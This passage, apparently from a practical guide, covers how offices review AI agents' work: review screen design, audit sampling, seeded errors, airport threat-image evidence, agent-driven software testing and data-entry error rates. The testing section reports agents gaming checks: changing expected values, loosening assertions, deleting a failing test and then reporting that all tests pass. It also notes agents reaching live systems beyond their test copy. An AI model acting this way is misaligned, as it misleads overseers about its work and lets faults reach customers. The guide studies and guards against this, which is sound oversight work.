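The poor screen shows the agent's message, "I have entered the furniture invoice and checked all fields against the PDF. Submit?", with Allow and Deny buttons below it. The PDF is in another program, and the log, in a separate tab, lists 34 clicks by screen position. To find the error, the clerk would have to doubt the message, open the PDF, find the total and compare it with a form she can't see from the prompt. She has already approved 15 invoices with the same message this morning, and she presses Allow.

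The good screen starts with her original instruction, "Enter this invoice and leave the supplier's record unchanged." The left side shows the whole first page of the PDF, with the relevant lines highlighted, because a smaller piece selected by the agent might show the wrong figure. The right side shows the values now in the form, which the software has read from the accounts system. If the program is old and has no API, a current screenshot of the form can replace them.

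| Field | On the invoice | In the form | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Name in the letterhead | Same name | Supplier already on file |
| Amount | Total line, highlighted | Hidden until the clerk types the total | Last three invoices: €1,650 to €1,920 |
| Currency | Euros | Euros | Always euros so far |
| Bank account | Ends in 4471 | Ends in 4471 | Same as on file |
| Department | Not on the invoice | Sales (agent's assumption) | Last invoice charged to Facilities |

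The clerk types 1,840. The software then reveals the €1,480 in the form and highlights both numbers. She looks at the PDF again and corrects the entry. In the last row she sees that the agent assumed a department and that the previous invoice went to Facilities, so she changes the department too. The comparison column gives a new colleague some of what an experienced clerk has learned from years of typing in invoices. The clerk doesn't have to compare the account numbers, because the software stops the entry if they differ.

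The software composes a statement from the form and shows it above the buttons: "Submitting this entry will add €1,840 to Friday's payments, to the account ending in 4471, and charge Facilities." The buttons are Submit, Correct, Return to agent and Can't tell. When the reviewer presses Submit, the software checks that the form still contains the values she saw, sends it, and reads the saved record back from the accounts system. If the saved amount isn't €1,840, the software returns the entry to her queue before Friday.

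If she spends 45 seconds per invoice on the good screen and five seconds on the poor one, the good screen adds about 13 minutes a day for 20 invoices. Her 45 seconds is still less than the minute per invoice allowed for review in the earlier cost example.

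## Measuring whether review catches errors

To find out whether the better screen helps the clerk catch more errors, the office has to measure how often the agent is wrong and what share of its errors the reviewers find. It can estimate the error rate from an audit sample, a random selection of items that a person checks in full. It can estimate the catch rate with seeded errors, known mistakes placed in the review queue.

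An audit sample alone contains too few errors to measure the catch rate well. Suppose an auditor checks 300 invoices and finds that the agent got 12 wrong (4%), of which the reviewers had caught nine. The catch rate is then 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 91%. If the office seeds 40 errors and the reviewers catch 30, the estimate is again 75%, with an interval of about 60% to 86%. (The invoice figures here and below are illustrative.)

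*To Err Is Human* (2025), a study of an AI program that looks for mistakes in published AI papers, also used two methods. The researchers checked all 316 mistakes the program flagged in 60 randomly chosen papers to see how many were real. They also planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers to see what share it would catch.

With an error rate of 4% and a catch rate of 75%, 1% of invoices are still wrong after review (4% × 25%), or four out of 400 a month. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate alone, the number could be anywhere from two to six. This is precise enough for ordinary invoices, where a missed error takes half an hour to resolve. For changes of bank details, the agent and its reviewer do as well as the clerk alone at a catch rate of 75%. The true rate could be higher or lower, so the estimate isn't precise enough to show which arrangement does better.

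### Auditing from scratch

The auditor should work from the PDF without seeing the agent's entry or the reviewer's decision. She types in the fields herself, and the software compares them with the record. If she only looked over the finished entry, automation bias could lead her to miss the same errors as the reviewer. For the same reason, she shouldn't audit invoices she reviewed.

The software should compare her values with both the agent's original entry and the final record. The first comparison gives the agent's error rate. The second gives the share of invoices that are still wrong after review, including any where the reviewer changed a correct entry to a wrong one. An office that keeps only the final records will underestimate the agent's error rate, because it will count the reviewer's corrections as the agent's work.

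The office also has to write down what counts as an error before it starts. *One note in three* (2026) counted errors in the notes that three AI products write from medical consultations. The share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. An accounts office would have to decide, for example, whether a missing "Ltd" in a supplier's name is an error.

Statisticians use the name "rule of three" for the earlier limit of 3/n, which applies when an audit finds no errors. The rule comes from the probability that a random sample of n items contains no errors, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the agent gets a share p of the items wrong. For 300 items, this probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, which gives the earlier limit of 1 in 100. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons who had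 not yet seen a particular complication use the rule for samples of more than 30 patients.

### Which items to audit

The audit sample has to include items that nobody reviewed. Suppose the software sends the 100 most unusual invoices each month to the clerk and lets the other 300 through. If the agent makes a mistake that looks ordinary, the invoice will be among the 300, and an audit of the clerk's 100 can't find it. If the auditor checks 60 of the 300 and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three, or about 15 wrong invoices.

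*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated error checking in a US food-aid programme. In one version, the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect. When people reviewed only the flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When they also did ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, 25 did. With an AI that flagged every detectable error, the numbers were 21 and 27. These results depend on the rates the researchers assumed, but they suggest that checking unflagged cases is more useful when the AI misses more errors.

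A purely random sample will usually miss rare, costly items. If five of the 400 invoices involve a change of bank details, a monthly sample of 20 will include one of them about once every four months. The auditor should therefore check all five and take a random sample of the rest.

The office then has to correct for the uneven sampling when it calculates the overall error rate. Suppose it finds two errors in the five invoices with bank changes and one in a sample of 40 from the other 395. Adding these up gives three errors in 45 invoices, or 6.7%. But one error in 40 suggests about ten among the 395, so the estimated total is about 12 in 400, or 3%. Reporting the two groups separately is also useful, because the overall rate doesn't show that two of the five bank changes were wrong.

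### How to seed errors

Seeded errors should resemble the agent's real ones, so the best source is the list of errors from the audit. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts seeded with figures from an earlier period, figures from another company and transposed digits. On an invoice, the equivalents might be last month's due date, a similar supplier's account number, and €1,480 instead of €1,840.

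The catch rate depends on how hard the seeded errors are to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on errors planted in scientific papers, and almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. An office could therefore inflate its reviewers' catch rate by seeding obvious errors.

An office that plants errors to test its reviewers should include omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, and Litvak had made all seven by deleting something from the paper. These reviewers were AI systems, but a clerk may well have the same difficulty noticing that an agent left out the second page of an invoice. Litvak adds that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with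 those in real papers. An office won't know this about its own planted errors either, so it should record the catch rate for each type of error as well as the average.

Software should choose at random which items to alter and when. If all the seeded errors arrive on Monday morning, the office will measure only how well clerks perform when rested. Airports typically seed false threats in 1–4% of passengers' bags. At 3%, a company with 400 invoices a month would seed 12 errors a month and need more than three months to reach 40. A higher rate would give an answer sooner, but it would probably also raise the catch rate, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. The measured rate would then overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch once the seeding stops.

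The office must make sure that no seeded error ever takes effect. The safest method is to alter only the copy of the entry on the review screen. Whatever the clerk decides, the software records her answer, discards the altered copy and returns the agent's actual entry to her queue for a real review. Before Friday's payments, a program compares the number of seeded errors inserted with the number removed, and holds all the payments if they differ. If an old accounts system can't support this method, the office should run the exercise on a separate copy of the system.

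Reviewers should know that the office seeds errors and what it does with the results. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a miss with a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may work towards the measure. A clerk who fears for her job could query every entry, which would catch every seeded error but delay hundreds of sound invoices, so the office should also record how many sound entries reviewers query.

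### Evidence from airport screening

Airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, she examines the bag again without the inserted image. The system is meant to show screeners threats more often, give them regular feedback and measure how well they do.

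The evidence for inserting test items is strongest when the purpose is to measure reviewers' performance. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 tests in which images of prohibited items were inserted into X-ray scans. The tests were taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The researchers compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of finding the item in a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for the inserted images. The scores can therefore help to compare screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

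This may be partly because some inserted images look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 images, and the screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object. In others, its position was implausible, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse.

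*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 83 other screeners searched the same images. Threats at an odd angle to everything around them were slightly easier to spot. The researchers estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The contents of the bag mattered more. When the researchers left out the simplest bags, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. An office that seeds errors mainly in short, tidy invoices could likewise overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

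It's much less certain that inserting false threats makes screeners better at finding real ones. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. The study also had no comparison group that worked without false threats.

The feedback could even do harm. If a screener reports a threat and the system says that it was not a test, she may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, a clerk who queries an account number could wrongly assume that it is correct on learning that it was not a planted error. Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to keep doing covert tests. In an office, a manager could test the agent, the reviewer and the accounts system together by sending an invented invoice through the ordinary mailbox, with its payment blocked.

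An office is unlikely to collect enough data to score individuals fairly. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. At the airport, it took about 100 tests per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. It took 214 on average to reach 0.8, the recommended minimum when a low score has consequences for the person. Buser and colleagues confirmed that a standard formula predicts the effect of using more or fewer tests:

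r₂ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the original reliability and r₂ is the reliability with k times as many tests. With 12 tests instead of 100, k is 0.12 and the reliability falls from 0.7 to about 0.22, so most of the difference between two clerks' scores would be due to chance. Clerks may vary more or less than screeners, but a month's seeded errors can't identify the careless clerks.

The office should therefore pool results across reviewers and months. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommended aggregating the data and using a large, representative collection of threats. Missing records can make a pooled result unreliable. In *TSA Should Ensure Testing Data Are Complete and Fully Used* (2016), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, recommended that the agency in charge of airport security collect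 complete results from its airports and analyse them nationally.

### Review times and rejection rates

Most review software can easily record how long each decision takes and how often reviewers refuse, but these figures are harder to interpret than they look. A clerk who approves an invoice in three seconds can't have compared five fields with the PDF, but one who takes 45 seconds may have compared them or may just have been interrupted.

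Changes over time are more useful. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the work gets more complex. A manager who sees either pattern can seed a few more errors to check whether reviewers are missing more than before. A minimum review time would be a poor remedy, since reviewers can leave the screen open without reading it.

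A rejection rate becomes informative once an audit has measured the error rate. If the agent gets 4% of entries wrong and reviewers reject or fix only 1%, they can't be catching more than a quarter of the errors. If they reject or fix 4%, they might be catching all of the errors, but some of those entries could have been correct.

### When to review less, and when to go back

With the symbols of the cost rule, reviewing an item saves more than it costs if

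p·d·(L − f) > r

An office can start by reviewing everything, then move one type of item at a time to a sample, but only if reviewing every item would cost more than it saves even with p at the top of its confidence interval. Suppose an audit of 300 invoices has found no errors, which puts the top of the interval at about 1%. If review takes one minute per invoice and catches 75% of errors, and each caught error takes two minutes to fix, reviewing every invoice is worthwhile only if a missed error costs more than about 135 minutes. Ordinary invoices can therefore move to a sample, since a missed error in one costs 30 minutes, but the office should keep reviewing every change of bank details, where a missed error costs 10,000 minutes.

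The requirement of no errors in 300 is strict. An agent that gets only 0.5% of invoices wrong would meet it 22% of the time. The office could instead allow one error in 475 audited items or two in 630, which give about the same 1% limit. It should choose one of these rules in advance. If it restarts the count after every error, even a poor agent will eventually pass by chance.

The size of the later sample depends on the error rate the office wants to be able to detect. By the rule of three, if the error rate rises to 5%, the office needs to check 60 items to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. With 20 items, the chance is 64%. A company that pays its suppliers every Friday would need to check about 15 items before each payment to reach 60 a month.

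| Event | What the office does |
|---|---|
| The agent starts on a new type of item | Reviews every item and audits a random sample from scratch |
| The audit meets the limit chosen in advance, and missed errors are cheap | Reviews a random sample, plus every rare or costly item |
| The vendor updates the model, or the office changes its instructions | Reviews everything again until a new audit meets the limit |
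| The accounts program or a supplier's invoice changes its layout | Does the same for the items affected |
| Someone finds a serious error that got through | Reviews every item of that type, searches earlier items for the same mistake and adds it to the seeded errors |

After a model update, the audit of the earlier 300 invoices covers only an agent that the company no longer uses. The new version may well be better, but the old audit can't show that. The office therefore needs to know when the model changes, and should record the version in the action log if the vendor discloses it.

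If reviewers catch only 30% of seeded errors, extra review will achieve little until the office improves the review screen or reduces each reviewer's workload. Until then, the office should take the agent off tasks where a missed error is expensive. The whole rule is based on arithmetic and still needs testing in real offices.

### How long one person should review

Research doesn't support a single limit on how long people should review without a break. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, reported in its newsletter on a study that used inserted threat images. When the workload was high, screeners' detection rate began to fall after ten minutes, by 2% at first and then faster. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, screeners changed position about every 20 minutes.

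*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that specialists reading mammograms mostly got better as a session went on. The researchers suggest this may be because the specialists could look at each image for as long as they needed, whereas a signal on a radar screen soon disappears. They also mention a study of 22 baggage screeners who set their own pace, which found only limited evidence that performance declined. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review of research on shift work, describes the evidence on how long people can work without a break as often contradictory, perhaps because the jobs differ so much.

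A clerk with a queue of invoices is more like the mammogram reader if nobody hurries her, though her work is more repetitive and she may care less about the result. An office could compare catch rates early and late in a session, but it would need about 80 seeded errors in each group to reliably detect a fall from 80% to 60%. Few offices will have that many within a year. Until they do, sessions of 20 to 30 minutes with other work in between are a cautious choice. At 45 seconds per invoice, a clerk can finish a day's 20 invoices in one session.

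Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks, or between doing the same task with and without AI. They haven't tested this on people who review agents. In an accounts office, the from-scratch audit could be the task without AI. A clerk could spend one morning a week entering a colleague's sampled invoices from the PDFs. This would give her a break from the approval screen, maintain her knowledge of the suppliers and provide the data for the agent's error rate.

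## Software testing

Reviewers in software testing often have no exact written description of what the program should do, so they can't check the agent's work the way a clerk checks an invoice entry against the supplier's PDF. The agent may also write the tests itself, so if it is told to make every test pass, it can do that by changing the tests.

A test script is a short program that operates the software as a user would and compares the result with the expected one. Scripts usually run on a copy of the software, which makes testing a good early task for agents. But if an agent's edit stops a script from checking for a fault, the fault may reach customers in the next release.

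### Five tasks for an agent

Playwright, a tool for testing websites in a real browser, provides three AI agents. A planner explores the application and writes a test plan, a generator turns the plan into scripts, and a healer reruns failed scripts and tries to repair them. The finished scripts can run without an AI agent. Sorting failures by cause should be a separate step before repair, because an agent that goes straight to repair assumes that the fault is in the script rather than the application.

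| Task | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore the application | A request such as "plan tests for guest checkout" and a script that opens the shop | A plan with steps and expected results | It leaves out a feature, or lists a fault as the expected result |
| Write scripts | The plan and the running application | Scripts | They press buttons that don't exist, or test a stand-in for the real program |
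| Run scripts | The scripts and a test copy | Passes, failures, logs and screenshots | A slow page looks like a fault |
| Sort failures | The logs, the screenshots and the latest code change | A cause for each failure | It dismisses a real fault as an outdated test |
| Repair scripts | A failing script and the current screen | A passing script, or a skipped one | The script no longer checks what it used to |

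In *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, Lee (2026) analysed 300 consecutive reports from an autonomous test-repair system used on a large business application. In 113 reports, the system produced no script that could run, although its plans looked sound. In 120, a page took too long to load or the test environment failed in a similar way, and 36 involved a button or command the model had invented. These figures come from one researcher and one application. The 113 reports were also consecutive, which suggests a single defect in the system.

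An agent's errors can come from the tools it uses to read a screen, click and receive results, rather than from the AI model. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) reports 335 confirmed failures of this kind in 40 projects, with effects such as wrong results and endless loops. An agent may therefore report a fault in the software it is testing when the fault is in its own tools.

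Agents that write scripts also use many mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. According to *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' changes to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other changes. Mocks have good uses, such as testing a checkout without charging a card. But if a mock always returns the right price, the test will pass even when the real price calculation is broken.

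### The oracle problem

The oracle problem is the difficulty of determining the correct expected result of a test. Suppose that a shop sells a lamp for €120 and a discount code takes 10% off. A checkout test enters the code and expects a total of €108. An agent can see the total on the screen, but it can't tell from the screen what the total should be. Playwright's planner can optionally take a document with the product's requirements. Without it, if the discount is already broken, the planner may write down €120 as the expected result.

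*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often this happens with tests of program code. The researchers planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries and had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, write tests for the changed code. The model saw only the faulty version. The researchers then ran each test on the faulty and correct versions.

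Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Anyone who later fixed the fault would see such a test fail and might think the fix was wrong. Only 2.4% to 4.8% of the tests revealed the fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the correct code. The rest gave the same result on both.

The usual rule for accepting a generated test explains part of the gap. The model revises its test until the test passes on the given code, and existing tools discard tests that never pass. A test that finds a fault in that code fails, so it is revised or discarded even though a company would want to see it.

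The researchers also followed the misleading tests through later changes to the libraries, and 83% to 91% still accepted the fault at the end. The faults were artificial, though, and the researchers had kept only those that the libraries' existing tests missed. A stronger model might detect more of them, but any model will have the same difficulty if it has to infer the right result from faulty code.

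Giving the model a written requirement may help. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) had five models write expected results from a plain-language requirement, without showing them the code. The results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program's behaviour. However, the study used only ten real bugs, and the researchers wrote each requirement themselves after seeing how developers had fixed the bug. In practice, someone would still have to write the requirements.

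### A repair that hides a fault

Now suppose a new version of the shop shows €120 at checkout, and the test fails. The new version may have broken the discount, or the company may have ended the offer, in which case €120 is right and the test is out of date. The agent sees the same screen in both cases.

If the agent "repairs" a failing discount test by changing the expected value from €108 to €120, the test passes. The agent can then truthfully report that all tests pass, but the report would mislead the reader. If the discount is broken and 300 customers use the code in the first week, the shop overcharges them by €3,600 in total.

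Changing the expected value is only one way to get this test to pass. The agent could replace the check "the total is €108" with "a total appears". It could change the lamp's price in the test data to €108, but then the test would no longer check the discount. It could also skip or delete the test. Playwright's healer returns a skipped test if it concludes that the function is broken, so the test that found the fault may no longer show up as a failure.

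Lee observed two of these shortcuts. In one group of tests, the agent replaced a check that a value was exactly 5 with one that accepts almost any value. In another, it deleted a test on the seventh attempt and then reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. Seven of the ten groups ended with every test passing, or five if these two are excluded.

*Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 pull requests (proposed code changes) in 391 Java projects. The odds that a change deleted tests were 23% to 49% lower when an agent had helped than when people worked alone, and the odds that it modified tests were also lower. But the study covered only changes that the projects had accepted, so it leaves out any test deletions that agents proposed and reviewers rejected. Agents are also probably more likely to weaken tests when their whole task is to make failing tests pass.

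### Which repairs need a person

An agent can safely repair how a script reaches a result, but a person should approve any change to what the script checks.

| Proposed edit | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find the Pay button in its new position | Agent | The test still pays and still expects €108 |
| Wait a little longer for the page | Agent, up to a fixed limit | A long wait could hide a shop that has become slow |
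| Change the lamp's price or the discount code | Person | The test may no longer cover the discount |
| Expect €120 instead of €108 | Person | Only the company knows whether the offer has ended |
| Accept any total | Person | The test would miss a wrong price |
| Replace the price calculation with a mock | Person | The test would no longer use the real calculation |
| Skip or delete the test | Person | Nothing would check the discount |

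Even a moved button can be a problem, since customers may not be able to find it in its new place. The team can let the agent make the repair but list all such repairs for a tester to review before the release.

These limits shouldn't depend on the agent's instructions. Lee recommends that software compare each script before and after a repair, and send it to a person if an expected result has changed or it has fewer tests. The team can also keep expected results and test data in separate files that the agent's account can read but not edit. Limiting the number of repair attempts helps too. In Lee's data, every group that ended with all tests passing got there within seven attempts, while one group that never did used 16 attempts.

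A human reviewer needs a clear question. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes tests for a code change before the change goes live. If a test passes on the old version and fails on the new one, the system has found a change in behaviour. During the trial, the researchers sent the engineer a short message that described this change, without the test code, and asked whether it was intended.

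They asked 41 such questions. Eight uncovered real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers said they could dismiss an intended change within a few minutes, so the other 33 questions took little of their time. The trial doesn't show how often engineers mistook a bug for an intended change.

For the shop, the question would be: "With the discount code, the lamp used to cost €108 and now costs €120. Is that intended?" The owner can answer this without reading a script. If she were asked to approve an "updated checkout test", she wouldn't see that she was deciding whether the new price is right.

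### False alarms and unstable tests

When an agent looks for faults itself, testers need to know its precision (the share of its reports that are real faults) and its recall (the share of real faults that it reports). *WebTestBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that test websites, counts a fault as missed even if the agent never planned a test for it. The agent's bug reports don't show which features it left out of its test plan, so a tester should compare the plan with the list of features.

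*RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026) describes a system that starts from a code change and works out what users might notice. It runs the same steps on the old and new versions, compares the screenshots and judges each difference against the purpose of the change. The researchers tested it on 111 changes to four programs, including the Firefox browser. Of its 319 reports, 148 were real, a precision of 46.4%. The other 171 were false alarms, about three for every two changes.

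Even so, the system found faults that the projects' own tests and reviewers had missed. Of the previously unknown bugs it reported, 26 were still present in the latest versions. Developers have fixed 16 of these, confirmed two more and judged two to be intended behaviour. The other six are still under discussion. On average, testing one change took 55 minutes and cost about $6, not counting the time people spent reading the reports.

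Unstable displays and badly timed screenshots caused 78 of the 171 false alarms (46%). For example, the system took a screenshot before the page had finished loading, or two panels appeared in a different order each time. In another 47 cases, the AI model made a reasoning error or described something that wasn't on the screen. Another 17 were changes the developers had made on purpose, such as greying out a button until the user met certain conditions.

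Ordinary test scripts can also be flaky, meaning that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same version of the program. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an estimate that investigating such failures cost Microsoft about $7.2 million for a single product. Even if each of 200 scripts falsely fails only once in 200 runs, about 63% of complete test runs will contain at least one false failure (1 − 0.995^200). Testers who see false failures every day may well stop reading failure reports.

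An agent can resolve many of these cases by rerunning the unchanged script on the same version. But a rule that accepts any script that passes once in three attempts is dangerous, because if a real fault appears in one run out of five, the script will meet that standard 99% of the time. The software should therefore record every failure, even if a later run passes, and a person should look at scripts that fail repeatedly.

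Other failures come from outdated scripts. *Finding the Pivots to Repair Broken Source-Test Evolution Using LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which broken tests contributed to about one-fifth of failures. The share will vary between companies, but at that rate an agent that blamed every failure on an outdated script would be wrong about four times out of five.

Developers seem to like automatic repairs of unstable tests. In *FlakyGuard* (2025), 19 developers rated the quality of such repairs at an average of 4.42 out of 5. Their ratings don't measure whether the repaired tests still catch faults, which a team can check by deliberately adding faults to the code.

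### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, a tool makes small faulty copies of the program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. If a test fails, it has caught the fault. Mutation testing therefore measures test scripts in much the same way as seeded errors in the review queue measure reviewers. The result is

mutation score = faults caught / (faults planted − harmless changes)

Harmless changes are edits that make no difference to what the program does. For the lamp, a tool might make these five edits to the price calculation:

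| Edit to the program | Total for the lamp | Test that expects €108 | Test that accepts any total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10% instead of subtracting it | €132 | Catches it | Misses it |
| Ignore the code | €120 | Catches it | Misses it |
| Take off 20% | €96 | Catches it | Misses it |
| Take off €12 whatever the price | €108 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Multiply by 0.9 instead of subtracting 10% | €108 | Harmless change | Harmless change |

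The original test scores three out of four, and the weakened one scores zero. To catch the fault that the original test misses, the shop needs a second test with an item at another price. The score can also help check repairs. If a script caught three planted faults before the agent repaired it and catches none afterwards, the agent has weakened it.

Mutation testing doesn't solve the oracle problem, though. A script that wrongly expects €120 would still fail if a planted fault raised the total to €240, so it could get a good score. The score shows whether a test detects changes in the program, but a person still has to say which total is right.

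Teams often instead measure line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. This measure is weaker because the test that accepts any total runs the same lines as the one that expects €108. Charoosaei and colleagues planted faults in three mature, widely used libraries, and the libraries' own tests caught 59%, 54% and 16% of the faults they could test.

Running every test on thousands of mutants takes a lot of computing time. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that plants fewer, more relevant faults. An AI model reads about an earlier privacy bug and writes similar faults into the code. It then writes tests that pass on the real program and fail on the faulty copy. The system produced 571 new tests, and Meta would have thrown away 277 of them if it had looked only at line coverage.

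Engineers at Meta accepted 73% of the AI-generated tests they reviewed, although they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The researchers had already screened some of the tests by hand, which may have raised the acceptance rate. The AI system only proposes tests that pass on the current program, so if the program has a bug, an accepted test can have the wrong expected result.

### Keeping tests away from live systems

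All of this assumes the agent is working on a copy of the system. A checkout test that reaches the live shop can charge a card, reserve the last item in stock or send a customer a false confirmation. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents under test had reached real organisations through misconfigured setups.

Google advises developers to run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine. This protects the computer that runs the agent, but it may not protect the shop. An agent with internet access and a working password for the live shop can place real orders from inside the sandbox. An agent could also leave the test copy without any attack or malice. If the copy is down, an agent whose task is to complete a purchase might search for the shop's name and open the live site.

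Even if the settings are labelled "test", one of them may still point to the live payment service, so the label doesn't prove that the test copy is separate from the live shop. Before the first run, someone should use the agent's own account and network connection to try to reach the live shop, its database, its mail server and the payment service, and every attempt should fail. The same person should then place a marked order in the test copy and confirm that it doesn't appear in the live order list and that no email goes out.

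The test copy should contain invented customers, since the real customer list contains real email addresses. It also needs its own passwords and payment keys that can't move money. A program should repeat the connection checks before every series of tests, because a colleague may copy settings from the live shop when installing a new version. If any connection succeeds, the program should stop the tests before the agent starts.

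### Decisions that stay with people

People have to decide what the software should do. When the shop's owner confirms that the discount has ended, the team should record her name, the date and the reason next to the new expected result. Otherwise the next tester who sees 120 in the script can't tell whether someone decided on it or an agent copied it from the screen.

Human reviewers also have to decide how serious a fault is. If a discount code produces the wrong total, an agent can describe the fault and draft a severity rating, but the rating depends on facts outside the program, such as how many customers have the code and whether the company has just advertised it. At Meta, researchers analysed four of eight bugs in detail before concluding that each would have caused a serious failure.

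Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the new version. She may reasonably release it with a crooked icon, or hold it back because of one wrong price even if every other test passes. The pass rate is not enough for this decision, so the testing software should also list the failures that someone dismissed as unstable, the expected results that changed, and the tests that an agent skipped or deleted. A result of "498 of 498 tests passed" looks perfect unless she can see that the previous version had 500 tests and that one of the two missing tests checked the discount.

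## Data entry

In data entry, the document usually shows the right value, so a clerk rarely has to work out what the result should be, as a software tester does. The main difficulty is volume. A company with 400 invoices a month and five fields per invoice has 2,000 values to get right, and a wrong one looks like any other number. (The invoice figures in this section are illustrative.)

### One amount, from scan to record

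Suppose the furniture supplier's scanned invoice shows a total of "1.840,00 €", with a point for the thousands and a comma for the cents. The amount passes through five steps on its way into the accounts.

| Step | What the agent should do | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read 1.840,00 | Swaps two digits and reads 1.480,00 |
| Matching to a field | Use it as the amount due | Takes the figure before tax from the row above |
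| Converting | Turn it into 1840.00 euros | Enters 1.84, or 1,840 dollars |
| Typing | Put it in the Amount box | Types it in the Tax box |
| Saving | Save the entry once | Saves it twice and creates a duplicate |

An agent can read a document well and still pick the wrong value. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues tested AI models on 750 synthetic bank cheques. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found almost every correct date but also returned other text that looked like a date, giving 304 right dates and 686 wrong ones.

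AI agents may invent values for fields that are blank on the document. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), which tested models on receipts, found that Gemini 3 Pro often made up a plausible invoice number when the receipt had none. When the total was missing, models tried to add up the lines and sometimes got the sum wrong. A smaller model more often left values out or confused digits such as 1 and 7. An agent needs a way to report "not on the document", or it may try to fill every blank.

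An agent can create duplicate entries if a confirmation message disappears too soon. Liu and colleagues point out that agents see the screen as separate screenshots and can miss brief signals. If an agent misses "Entry saved", it may press Submit again, and the company may pay the supplier twice.

### How often people make mistakes

The best evidence on human error comes from medical research. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from papers published between 1978 and 2008.

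| Method | Fields with an error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding values in patients' records | 6.57% | 5.51–7.72% |
| Optical scanning | 0.74% | 0.21–1.60% |
| Single entry from a structured form | 0.29% | 0.24–0.35% |
| Double entry from a structured form | 0.14% | 0.08–0.20% |

In double entry, two people type the same data independently and a third settles any differences. At the single-entry rate, about 1.4% of five-field invoices would contain an error, close to the 1% assumed for the clerk in the earlier cost example. The far higher rate for patients' records suggests that finding the right value is harder than typing it. The error rate for invoices is probably between these two, since their layout varies but the total has a label.

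Few of these papers compared methods directly, and Garza and colleagues warn that different counting rules can change an error rate by a factor of two or more. Error rates also vary between workplaces. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes double entry at four sites, where the share of values with a first-pass error ranged from 0.015% to 2.12%. The final rate was 0% at every site, but this covers only errors that made the two entries differ, so it would leave out any case where both typists made the same mistake.

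Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 students to double entry, single entry with no checking, or visual checking, in which they compared their entries with the paper originals by eye. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than single entry.

A smaller experiment with planted errors had similar results. Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues (2011), in *Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking*, had 38 students each check 680 existing entries. Visual checking left an average of 12.42 errors, double entry left 0.47, and having someone else read the paper records aloud left 1.14, although only seven students used that last method.

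The participants were students with no stake in the data, so an experienced clerk may do better. But a clerk who looks over a form that an agent has filled in and then submits it is doing a visual check, the weakest method in both experiments.

### How often AI models make mistakes

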